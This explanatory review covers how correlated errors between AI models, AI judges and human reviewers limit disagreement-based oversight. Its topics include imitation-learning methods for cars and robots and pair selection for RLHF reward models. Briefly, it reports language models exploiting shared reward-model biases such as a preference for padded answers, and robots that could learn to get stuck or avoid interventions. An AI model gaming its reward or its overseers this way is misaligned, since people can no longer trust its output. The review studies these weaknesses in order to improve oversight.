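The software compared the two steering angles 30 times a second and added up the differences over one second. It flagged the moment as difficult if the total passed a threshold. The threshold that worked best corresponded to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

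Fridman and colleagues tested these flags on 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot handed it over. They write in the abstract that human annotators had labelled these as challenging, but in the body of the paper they count every disengagement as a situation that a human handled better. By that standard, a driver taking over to leave the motorway counts as a difficult case.

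The study's headline accuracy of 90.4% was measured on a balanced sample of one-second windows. Half came from the period between five seconds before a disengagement and one second after it, and half from other driving, so guessing would score 50%. On the road, windows near a disengagement are much rarer, because 6,500 such periods add up to about 11 hours, less than 3% of the 420 hours. If the flags were wrong on 9.6% of each kind of window, they would go off during about one second in ten of ordinary driving, and roughly four flags in five would be false alarms.

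The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where a screen warned the driver of disagreements within a fifth of a second. They demonstrated it in evening rush-hour traffic and reported that it seemed to help warn of difficult situations, but did not measure whether the warnings made people drive more safely.

### Measuring how far two judges share errors

Two accurate classifiers will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. If two independent classifiers are each right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. At 50% accuracy, they would match on only half. Raw agreement therefore depends on how accurate the classifiers are as well as how similar their errors are.

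Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, separates the two:

(observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

The observed match is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and the expected match is the share that independent judges with the same accuracies would produce. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the observed match is 86.2% and the expected match is 60.4%, which gives 0.65, compared with about 0.27 for the earlier example of 1,000 cases. VGG-16 was wrong on 80% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, but on only 29% of all images.

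*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this measure for counting two different wrong answers as a match. Its alternative, CAPA, uses the same formula but counts a match only when the answers are the same. The expected match assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. This formula gives about 0.50 for the first choices of the two image networks. The lower figure is more relevant to a disagreement rule, because a person still checks the case when the two networks give different wrong answers.

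CAPA can also use the probabilities that models give to each option. If one model gives 51% to yes and 49% to no, and another gives the reverse, CAPA counts them as about half in agreement instead of completely opposed.

Two models with little else in common can give the same wrong answer because it is a tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating the expected match from the wrong answers other models gave to the same question. They also leave out the cases both models got right, since those give no information about how the models fail.

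Two judges' errors can overlap even when they work separately, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and two judges working separately each get half of the hard cases wrong and none of the easy ones. Each judge is then wrong on 25% of all cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.25% of cases, but both are wrong on 12.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces this argument to work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee, and adds that models with similar training data also tend to find the same cases hard.

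### More capable models make more similar errors

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggested that changing the network architecture might not be enough to make errors more diverse.

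Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for shared developers and, where they had the information, shared architectures. Some of the overlap is hard to explain. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

When one model grades another, the errors they share affect the grade. In Goel and colleagues' study, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made errors like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

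Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini, so changing the provider made almost no difference.

### People and models judging photographs

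Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) directly compare a second model with a person in *Can You Trust What You See?*. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food or a dented car, and used each of six image generators to imitate every photograph. Four models judged whether each of the 1,400 images was real, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each.

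The models' errors correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's errors at only 0.26 to 0.34. All four models mistook the same 39% of the fakes for real photographs, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. Having people check every fake on which the models disagreed would therefore reveal only about 31% of the fakes that an average model missed, compared with 82% if the errors had been independent.

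Comparing the models with people worked better. The majority of people were right and the majority of models wrong on 18.8% of images, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. Settling every dispute correctly would fix about 55% of the model majority's errors.

People and models differ partly because they use different cues. One fake image showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models called it real with high confidence, citing cues such as natural lighting and texture. Asking people to check only low-confidence answers would not have caught this error. The models were generally less accurate when they reported the highest confidence.

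The study had fewer than three human judgements per image on average, and chance variation in so few judgements makes the correlation between people and models look lower than it is. The models' correlation with each other is partly due to large differences in how easily they detect each image generator's fakes. On average they caught 98% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 6% of those from the hardest. This difference alone makes their errors fall on the same images.

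People's errors were more independent, but people were still wrong on about 35% of the images. They called 51% of the real receipts fake, often because of creases or uneven text. The models never called a real photograph fake, so in this test a model was always right when it called an image fake. Only images that a person called fake and the models called real needed a further judgement. Automatically taking the person's side would have meant rejecting more than a third of the real photographs.

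### How much a different second judge helps

A second model can still be useful when its errors correlate with the first model's, but the correlation is a reason to choose it carefully. The errors of two models with different training usually overlap less than the errors of two copies of the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from one model and at 0.59 between answers from different models.

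Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves little independent information. If N answers correlate at r, their average is as reliable as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent answers. Thirty different models whose answers correlate at 0.59 are equal in reliability to about 1.65 independent models. Thirty people whose errors correlate at 0.3, the upper end of the usual range for human forecasters, are equal to about three independent people.

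Software experiments show how much this diversity reduces failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. When five programs came from a mixture of models, the vote achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all five came from the same model.

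In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions tended to fail on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI agents wrote 48 versions. On a million test inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

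Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. These figures overstate the benefit of diversity. One very poor version accounted for more than half of the original average, and almost any vote would overrule it. Also, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, so the 10,296 trios with at least two of those versions could not have failed. Of the other 7,000 trios, 1,548 (22%) avoided failure because their members' errors fell on different inputs.

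A second model reviewing the same work can find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. The evidence is also weak because Song could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

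Shared errors can be rare. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same answer and had it marked wrong on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a format the grading software did not accept. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. A disagreement rule would have missed the few genuine errors among the six.

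The most independent second judge is not always the best one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and smaller open models were barely correlated (0.07), but the open models were less accurate and so would dispute more correct answers. In the study of numerical estimates, no mixed team of models did significantly better than the best single-model team.

How different two models look is also a poor guide to how many errors they share. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and found that pairs whose written answers differed more in meaning shared just as many errors. Pairs that differed more in how they put their text together did share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou measured this difference by how much one model's answers helped a compression program shorten the other's. After correction for chance, the most different pairs shared about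 half as many failures as the most similar. They did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a system more accurate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring each pair directly on cases with known errors. The test compares how often the second judge misses the first judge's errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. A second judge that misses the first judge's errors twice as often as the planted ones does worse on the errors it is there to catch. An organisation would need to repeat the test whenever either model changes, and could also use it on a human reviewer.

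## Cars and robots: learning from moments when the human acts differently

When a model drives a car or moves a robot arm, each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. One small error by the car or robot can therefore lead to more, so developers need human answers for situations that a competent human would rarely get into.

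### Why copying a good driver is not enough

The simplest way to train a driving model is behavioural cloning. Developers record what a human driver sees and does, and train the model to predict the driver's actions. But good drivers seldom get into dangerous situations, so the recordings contain few examples of them. If the model drifts towards the edge of the road, for instance, its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes it even further from the situations it trained on.

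Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a model with an error rate of ε in the situations a human driver meets can make as many as T²ε errors over T decisions. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 decisions and a drive takes 100 decisions. If its errors didn't affect the situations it met later, it would average 0.1 errors per drive. If the first error leaves it in situations where it always errs, an error halfway through the drive leads to about 50 wrong decisions, and the average rises to about five per drive. The formula gives an upper limit of ten.

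Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects human answers in the situations the model itself gets into:

1. A person drives, and the developer trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
3. A person gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new model and goes back to step 2.

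After enough rounds, at least one of the models will have a low error rate in the situations its own driving produces. The extra errors then grow in proportion to T instead of T², if a good driver could quickly recover from any single wrong action. If each wrong action adds at most three errors, the model in the example makes at most about 0.3 extra errors per drive.

Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game where a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space. A model trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and it never fell after 15 rounds. In a second game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained only on the program's play often ended up pressed against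 obstacles, a position the program had never had to escape.

### Ways to decide when the human takes over

DAgger has a person label every recorded situation, including the many that the model handles well, so it does not use disagreement to choose what people check. The labeling is also awkward. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by reacting to how the car responds. When the model is in control, turning the wheel does nothing, so the person's labels get worse. Later versions keep DAgger's loop but have a person take control only at selected moments.

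Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger method, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network to predict whether the driving model's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The threshold was 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the difference exceeded it in about 22% of the first training examples. When the second network predicts a difference above the threshold, the expert takes over, and only those moments become new training examples.

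They compared SafeDAgger with ordinary DAgger in a racing simulator, giving both the same number of new examples. Ordinary DAgger drew its examples at random from a much larger set. SafeDAgger's model improved much faster and drove the test tracks faultlessly after three rounds. However, the "expert" was a program that had the exact position of every car, so the experiment did not test what happens when the expert makes human mistakes.

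**EnsembleDAgger adds a committee.** A fixed threshold treats all differences in steering alike, although the same difference can be harmless on an empty road and fatal next to a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore lets the model act only if its action is close to the expert's and a committee of networks trained on the same data roughly agrees on what to do. As in query by committee, a wide spread of answers suggests that the training data contain few similar situations.

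The committee test worked better than the comparison with the expert. In a pendulum simulation, the comparison let the model act in scattered and often dangerous positions where its action matched the expert's by chance. The action is right in these cases, so the match is not a shared error, but the model has learned nothing about that region and its next action may well be wrong. In a harder simulation of a running robot, the committee test produced a better model for the same loss of performance during training. Using both tests together was always the most cautious option. The experts in these experiments were also computer controllers.

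**In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over.** The driver watches the model drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and hands control back once it is safe. Only the driver's actions while in control become labels. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger model had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger model had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned model had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger and cloned models each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

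Kelly and colleagues also used the drivers' decisions to set a danger threshold. They recorded how far the answers of the committee's networks differed each time a driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the model crashed about 12 times as often when it started from situations above the threshold as from those below it. The drawback of HG-DAgger is that somebody has to watch all the time and react quickly.

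### ThriftyDAgger: ten people and three robots

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) is designed to let one person look after several robots. A robot requests help when its situation is novel, meaning that a committee's proposed actions vary widely, or risky, meaning that the robot is unlikely to finish its task according to an estimate learned from earlier attempts. A robot trying to fit a ring over a peg may have been in the same position many times and still be likely to fail, so checking only for novelty would miss this case.

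The operator sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the robot requests help when a situation is either more novel or riskier than 99% of those it has met. Because either condition is enough, requests can exceed the budget. In the main simulation, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

ThriftyDAgger still uses disagreement, but to decide when the human can stop intervening. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the estimated risk has fallen below its usual level. This makes interventions fewer and longer, which saves effort if most of the effort goes into switching attention.

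In the first experiment, a person used a keyboard to help a simulated robot arm pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. In the second, ten participants each looked after three such robots while playing a card-matching memory game. With HG-DAgger, they skipped the game and watched the robots continuously. LazyDAgger, another method in the comparison, is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions.

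| Method | One robot: successes without help, out of 100 | Three robots: interventions | Three robots: tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

In the one-robot test, SafeDAgger interrupted people most often but did no better than cloning. Differences in action are a poor guide to when to interrupt in this task, because the arm can take many harmless routes through open space, while a tiny difference matters when the ring is at the peg. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from ThriftyDAgger cut its success rate to 49%.

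Part of ThriftyDAgger's advantage in the one-robot test may come from more human data. In successful training attempts, the person took about 44 actions per attempt with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20 with HG-DAgger. More human data does not explain the three-robot result, where participants took fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger than with any other method and still completed more tasks.

Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. After training, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger and none with cloning. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance. When a person could step in, both interactive methods succeeded every time.

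### Silent comparison in a fleet of cars

A carmaker can run a new model in customers' cars without letting it control anything, and compare its output with how the customers drive. Engineers call this shadow mode. When the model and the driver differ by more than a set amount, the car saves and uploads a few seconds of video and sensor data, and the company decides what the right answer was.

Tesla has publicly described parts of such a system. At its Autonomy Day in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the company trained a network to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Tesla ran the network silently in customers' cars and collected the cases it got wrong. In a 2021 conference talk about replacing radar with cameras, Karpathy said that Tesla had used 221 triggers for collecting data and seven rounds of this silent testing, called shadow mode.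 Some triggers compared two sensors, such as radar and camera. Others involved the driver, such as one that collected data when the network's output showed the car ahead slowing sharply but the driver did not brake.

Karpathy described a list of specific triggers that engineers wrote for specific problems. That is narrower than what commentators often infer, which is that every Tesla constantly compares a complete driving plan with its driver's behaviour and uploads all the differences. Tesla checked the cut-in network's predictions against what the other car did next rather than against the driver's reaction, which is less reliable.

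Silent comparison also has the weakness that DAgger was meant to fix. The human is driving, so the model only encounters situations that human driving produces. If the model's plan would have taken the car slightly too far left, the driver's steering still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the fleet records the error but not the situations it would have led to. Takeovers from a model that is driving do provide those situations, but they require letting an imperfect model drive.

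### When the driver is wrong

Suppose the model plans to drive at the speed limit of 50 km/h, and the driver does 60. Training on the driver's action teaches the model to speed. A driver looking at a phone may brake late, and a nervous one may take over when nothing is wrong. The disagreement rule selects all of these moments, and if developers train on them without first deciding whether the model or the driver was right, the model learns the driver's errors.

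Even a justified intervention can be a bad example for a model to copy. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A model that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Their method treats the intervention as a sign that something had gone wrong, without assuming that the human's action was right.

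It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher rewards. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the model must act in ways that rarely lead people to intervene to get the highest total. It can learn from the events leading up to an intervention, and it can become better than the person supervising it.

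Luo and colleagues tested the idea with simulated humans who were bad at the task but good at noticing when the robot was doing badly. In the table, 100 is the score of a very good controller, and the first column of numbers shows the simulated human's score when working alone.

| Task | Simulated human | Best DAgger version | RLIF, interventions at random | RLIF, interventions when the robot does badly |
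|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 20 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

Behavioural cloning without interventions scored 54, 44 and 65 on these tasks, so corrections from such unskilled humans seem to have been worse than none. RLIF did far better when the interventions were well timed, but with random timing it lost most of its advantage on two of the three tasks.

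They then used a real robot arm and a human operator. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total, the robot fitted a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

The method relies on when drivers take over rather than on how they drive. The model would not learn to speed from a driver who speeds while it is switched off. But if impatient drivers take over whenever the model keeps to the speed limit, each takeover penalizes it for obeying the law, and it learns to speed. Occasional needless interventions do less harm. The simulated humans in the main tests intervened without good reason about 5% of the time, but they did so at random, so these interventions did not push the model in any particular direction.

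A lack of interventions may also give the model too little information about what to do. If the supervisor only has an emergency stop, a car can avoid interventions by never leaving its parking space. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF gets worse as interventions carry less information. Its alternative, RIFT, uses interventions to improve an existing model and relies on that model for behavior the interventions don't determine.

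### What people do when they intervene

Most of these methods were developed with simulated humans, and real people behave differently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They trained a strong model for each task and used it to estimate how good every action was. By this measure, the robot's actions just before an intervention were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People tended to intervene when the robot had made no progress for a while or had gone backwards.

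Timing matters for any method that attributes an intervention to a particular action. If people wait until the robot is obviously stuck, the action that caused the trouble may come well before the one that is penalized. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to earlier actions, but it needs more data to do so. Delays cause a similar problem on robots that choose actions many times a second. *GAINS* (2026) handles late and inconsistent interventions by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of one average, and favoring actions whose bad outcomes are not too severe. It achieved a 22% higher success rate than RLIF.

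The eight people's corrections were also worse than the strong model's actions, and worse than the demonstrations people gave when they controlled the robot from the start. Often neither the person nor the robot was wrong. A person might guide the arm to grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both routes work, but a model that learns from a mixture of the two may do neither well. A disagreement rule would send such cases for checking even though there is no error to find.

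Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions a person took during an intervention, which makes it try similar ones. As interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot learns mainly from the task reward. Q-OIL has to keep the bonus from spreading to the steps before the intervention, because otherwise the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be helped. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

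They also built a simulated human that steps in when progress stalls. Tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Tests with an older kind of simulated human, which reacts to single bad actions, matched that order less closely. Results from the older kind, including RLIF's main tests, may therefore be an unreliable guide to which method works best with real supervisors.

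### Choosing driving clips: a 2026 comparison

A company that has collected far more driving than it can train on must then choose which clips to use. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared ways of making this choice. They trained a model on 1,000 ten-second clips, added clips from a pool of 31,539, and retrained it. The model's score, out of 100, combines nine measures of good driving, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

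One method picked the clips on which the model was least certain, measured by how evenly it spread its probability over 16,384 possible paths for each frame. Another method, Coreset, picked the clips that differed most from those already chosen. The study's own method is called MOSAIC.

| Clips added | Least certain | Random | Coreset | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
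| 1,000 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| 8,000 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 85.0 |

The model scored 72.0 before any clips were added. Adding the 250 least certain clips made it slightly worse, and even adding 8,000 of them improved it less than adding 1,000 random ones. On a second collection, from which the organisers had removed trivial driving, choosing clips by uncertainty still scored lower than choosing at random, but by less than a point however many clips were added. One possible explanation, which Dimlioglu and colleagues did not test, is that many of the uncertain clips in the larger collection were of little use for training, like the unanswerable questions about pictures that active learning kept selecting.

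MOSAIC estimates how much the model will gain from each kind of clip. It sorts the pool into groups, here by city, and ranks the clips in each group by how well the current model drives on them. It then trains the model briefly with 200 and 400 extra clips from each city and fits the curve a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) to each city's results, where n is the number of clips added, a is the most the city can contribute and τ sets how soon the gains run out. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, always from the city with the largest expected gain. It began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh when their expected gains shrank, and added Las Vegas clips last.

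The trial runs use computing time, so MOSAIC was not the best choice when computing was scarce. At the largest budget, it matched Coreset's result with 16% less computing, even counting the trial runs.

The uncertainty method in this study is a low-confidence rule, so its failure is not direct evidence against comparing a model with a driver. In a smaller but more direct test, Dimlioglu and colleagues ranked clips by imitation loss, which measures how far the model's planned path is from the driver's actual path. This ranking had little in common with the ranking by driving score. They did not train a model on clips chosen this way, but the result suggests that a large difference from the driver is a weak sign of bad driving. A model that overtakes a parked van a little earlier than the driver did may be driving just as well.

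### The moments a fleet cannot collect

If the driver and the silent model both miss a stop sign behind a branch, their actions match and the car uploads nothing. The same happens when the driver goes too fast in fog and the model would have done the same. A million cars would give the company more examples of drivers noticing what the model missed, but the comparison would still not record anything that both missed.

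Training on human driving makes this worse. If most drivers exceed the limit on a certain road, a model that learns from them will plan to do the same, and there will no longer be a disagreement to draw attention to that road. Uploads would also fall if the model became safer, so a company that judged progress by how rarely its model differed from its drivers could not tell whether the model had improved or had learned to speed.

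Other triggers can find some of these cases because they don't depend on the driver being right. The car's sensors can detect a collision or a sudden swerve, though only after things have gone wrong. Software can compare the car's speed with the limit on a map. Tesla checked its cut-in network against what the other car did next, so the check could reveal a wrong prediction even if the driver had made the same one. To find mistakes that break no recorded rule and happen to have no consequences, the company needs people to look at randomly chosen clips, including those in which the model and the driver agreed.

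## Reward models: choosing which pairs of answers people compare

A driving model can learn by copying a driver's steering. People who judge a chatbot's answers often could not write a better one for it to copy, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Twenty answers to one question make 190 pairs, so developers have to choose which pairs people compare.

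Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

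### The query rule of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games this way. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

The method for choosing pairs was a form of query by committee:

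1. Fit three reward predictors, each to a different random resample of the choices so far.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as people will see.
3. Have each predictor estimate which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
4. Show people the pairs on which these estimates have the highest variance.

Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with random pairs, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so there was no human error. Even so, the researchers write that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance" compared with random pairs. They call the variance a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each label would improve the reward model.

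A follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), dropped the rule because choosing clips to label by the committee's uncertainty had worked no better than choosing them at random, and calculating the uncertainty slowed down training.

The timing of when the pairs were collected mattered more. When all the labels came from the start of training, the predictors learned only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on forever. As with DAgger, people have to judge the situations that the current model gets into.

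### Three predictors and four pairs

An example with invented numbers shows which pairs the 2017 rule selects when the outputs are written answers. Each percentage is one predictor's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first answer.

| First answer v second answer | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C | Variance | People who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum v wrong sum | 95% | 90% | 85% | 0.002 | 10 of 10 |
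| Sound v unsound advice on an unfamiliar topic | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.060 | 9 of 10 |
| Blunt v gentle comments on a poem | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.107 | 5 of 10 |
| Padded v concise explanation | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0.0003 | 1 of 10 |

If the budget covers two labels, the rule selects the comments on the poem and the advice. The label for the advice is useful because almost everyone gives the same answer and two of the three predictors don't predict it. The label for the poem depends on who is asked.

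All three predictors wrongly give the padded explanation a high probability of being preferred, and the rule ranks that pair last. A random choice of two pairs would include it half the time. The error can also affect training. An estimate of 95% corresponds to a lead of about three points for the padded answer, so a language model trained on these scores can raise its score by padding its answers.

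### Choosing comparisons for language models

Recent studies disagree about whether choosing pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random. Most use another model in place of human raters, which makes large experiments affordable but leaves out much of the inconsistency of human judgments.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports the clearest gain. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers, and each member of a committee of reward models votes for the answer it scores highest. A cut-off recalculated for every batch separates prompts with scattered votes from prompts with similar votes. An outside reward model, standing in for people, labels one pair for each prompt with scattered votes, and the committee labels the other prompts.

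As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the outside model a random selection of the same share of prompts. In three runs with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, selection by votes gave a higher average win rate than random selection at every label budget. The outside model also judged which answers won. On a separate test with a different judge, AERO matched or slightly beat SEA, the closest earlier method, with 30–40% fewer labels. For one Qwen model, AERO used 31,500 labels and SEA used 45,300.

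*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over choosing pairs at random with the same label budget. The method tested picked the prompts on which the language model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Across four models of up to seven billion parameters and several AI judges, win rates were no better overall, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

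Selection did help one model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained to give harmless answers using random pairs, its average accuracy on general tests fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's answers already vary enough for a random sample to be informative. Their method uses a low-confidence rule rather than a committee, so the result does not directly contradict AERO.

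In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a method more similar to the 2017 rule. They had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways of picking two answers for an AI judge to label. Each way produced about 60,000 labelled pairs, which they used to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over starting scores of 0.506 for the language model and 0.290 for the reward model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

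| How the two answers were chosen | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large likely gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large possible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons was worse for fine-tuning than choosing at random, and not significantly better for the reward model. Choosing pairs of answers that probably differed a lot in quality worked far better. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The fine-tuning method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Random pairs worked much better with two other fine-tuning methods, but only when there were many of them.

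*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that pairs of almost equal quality are the most informative. The Bradley-Terry formula supports this. If a share p of people prefer the first answer, the information one label gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90% majority, so a label is nearly three times as informative when people are evenly split.

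The two views partly concern different purposes. Comparing near-ties helps measure scores precisely, while pairing a good answer with a bad one gives a language model a clear example to learn from. The case for near-ties also depends on all raters sharing the same underlying scores. If they don't, an even split may mean that half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

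### Preferences that every predictor shares

The padded explanation in the example reflects a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes as one of the most prominent biases of AI judges. If developers build a committee by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, every member can inherit this preference. Their predictions then agree on the pairs that would expose it, so people never see those pairs.

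Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared committees of reward models that were pretrained separately with committees whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained committees generalised better, and both kinds did better than a single reward model. But even the separately pretrained models all shared some errors, which language models trained on their scores exploited. Language models have also tended to make more similar errors as they have become more accurate.

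The committee in ActiveUltraFeedback is even less varied, because its members are small networks that all take their input from one frozen language model. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random starting points were enough to produce a diverse committee for scoring recorded behaviour, but that committee's members did not share a pretrained language model.

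Averaging the committee's scores does not remove a preference that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes shared errors that change the ranking of answers from those that don't. The ranking stays the same if every member scores all answers to a question two points too high. But if every member adds two points only to long answers, the average also favours long answers by two points, however many members the committee has.

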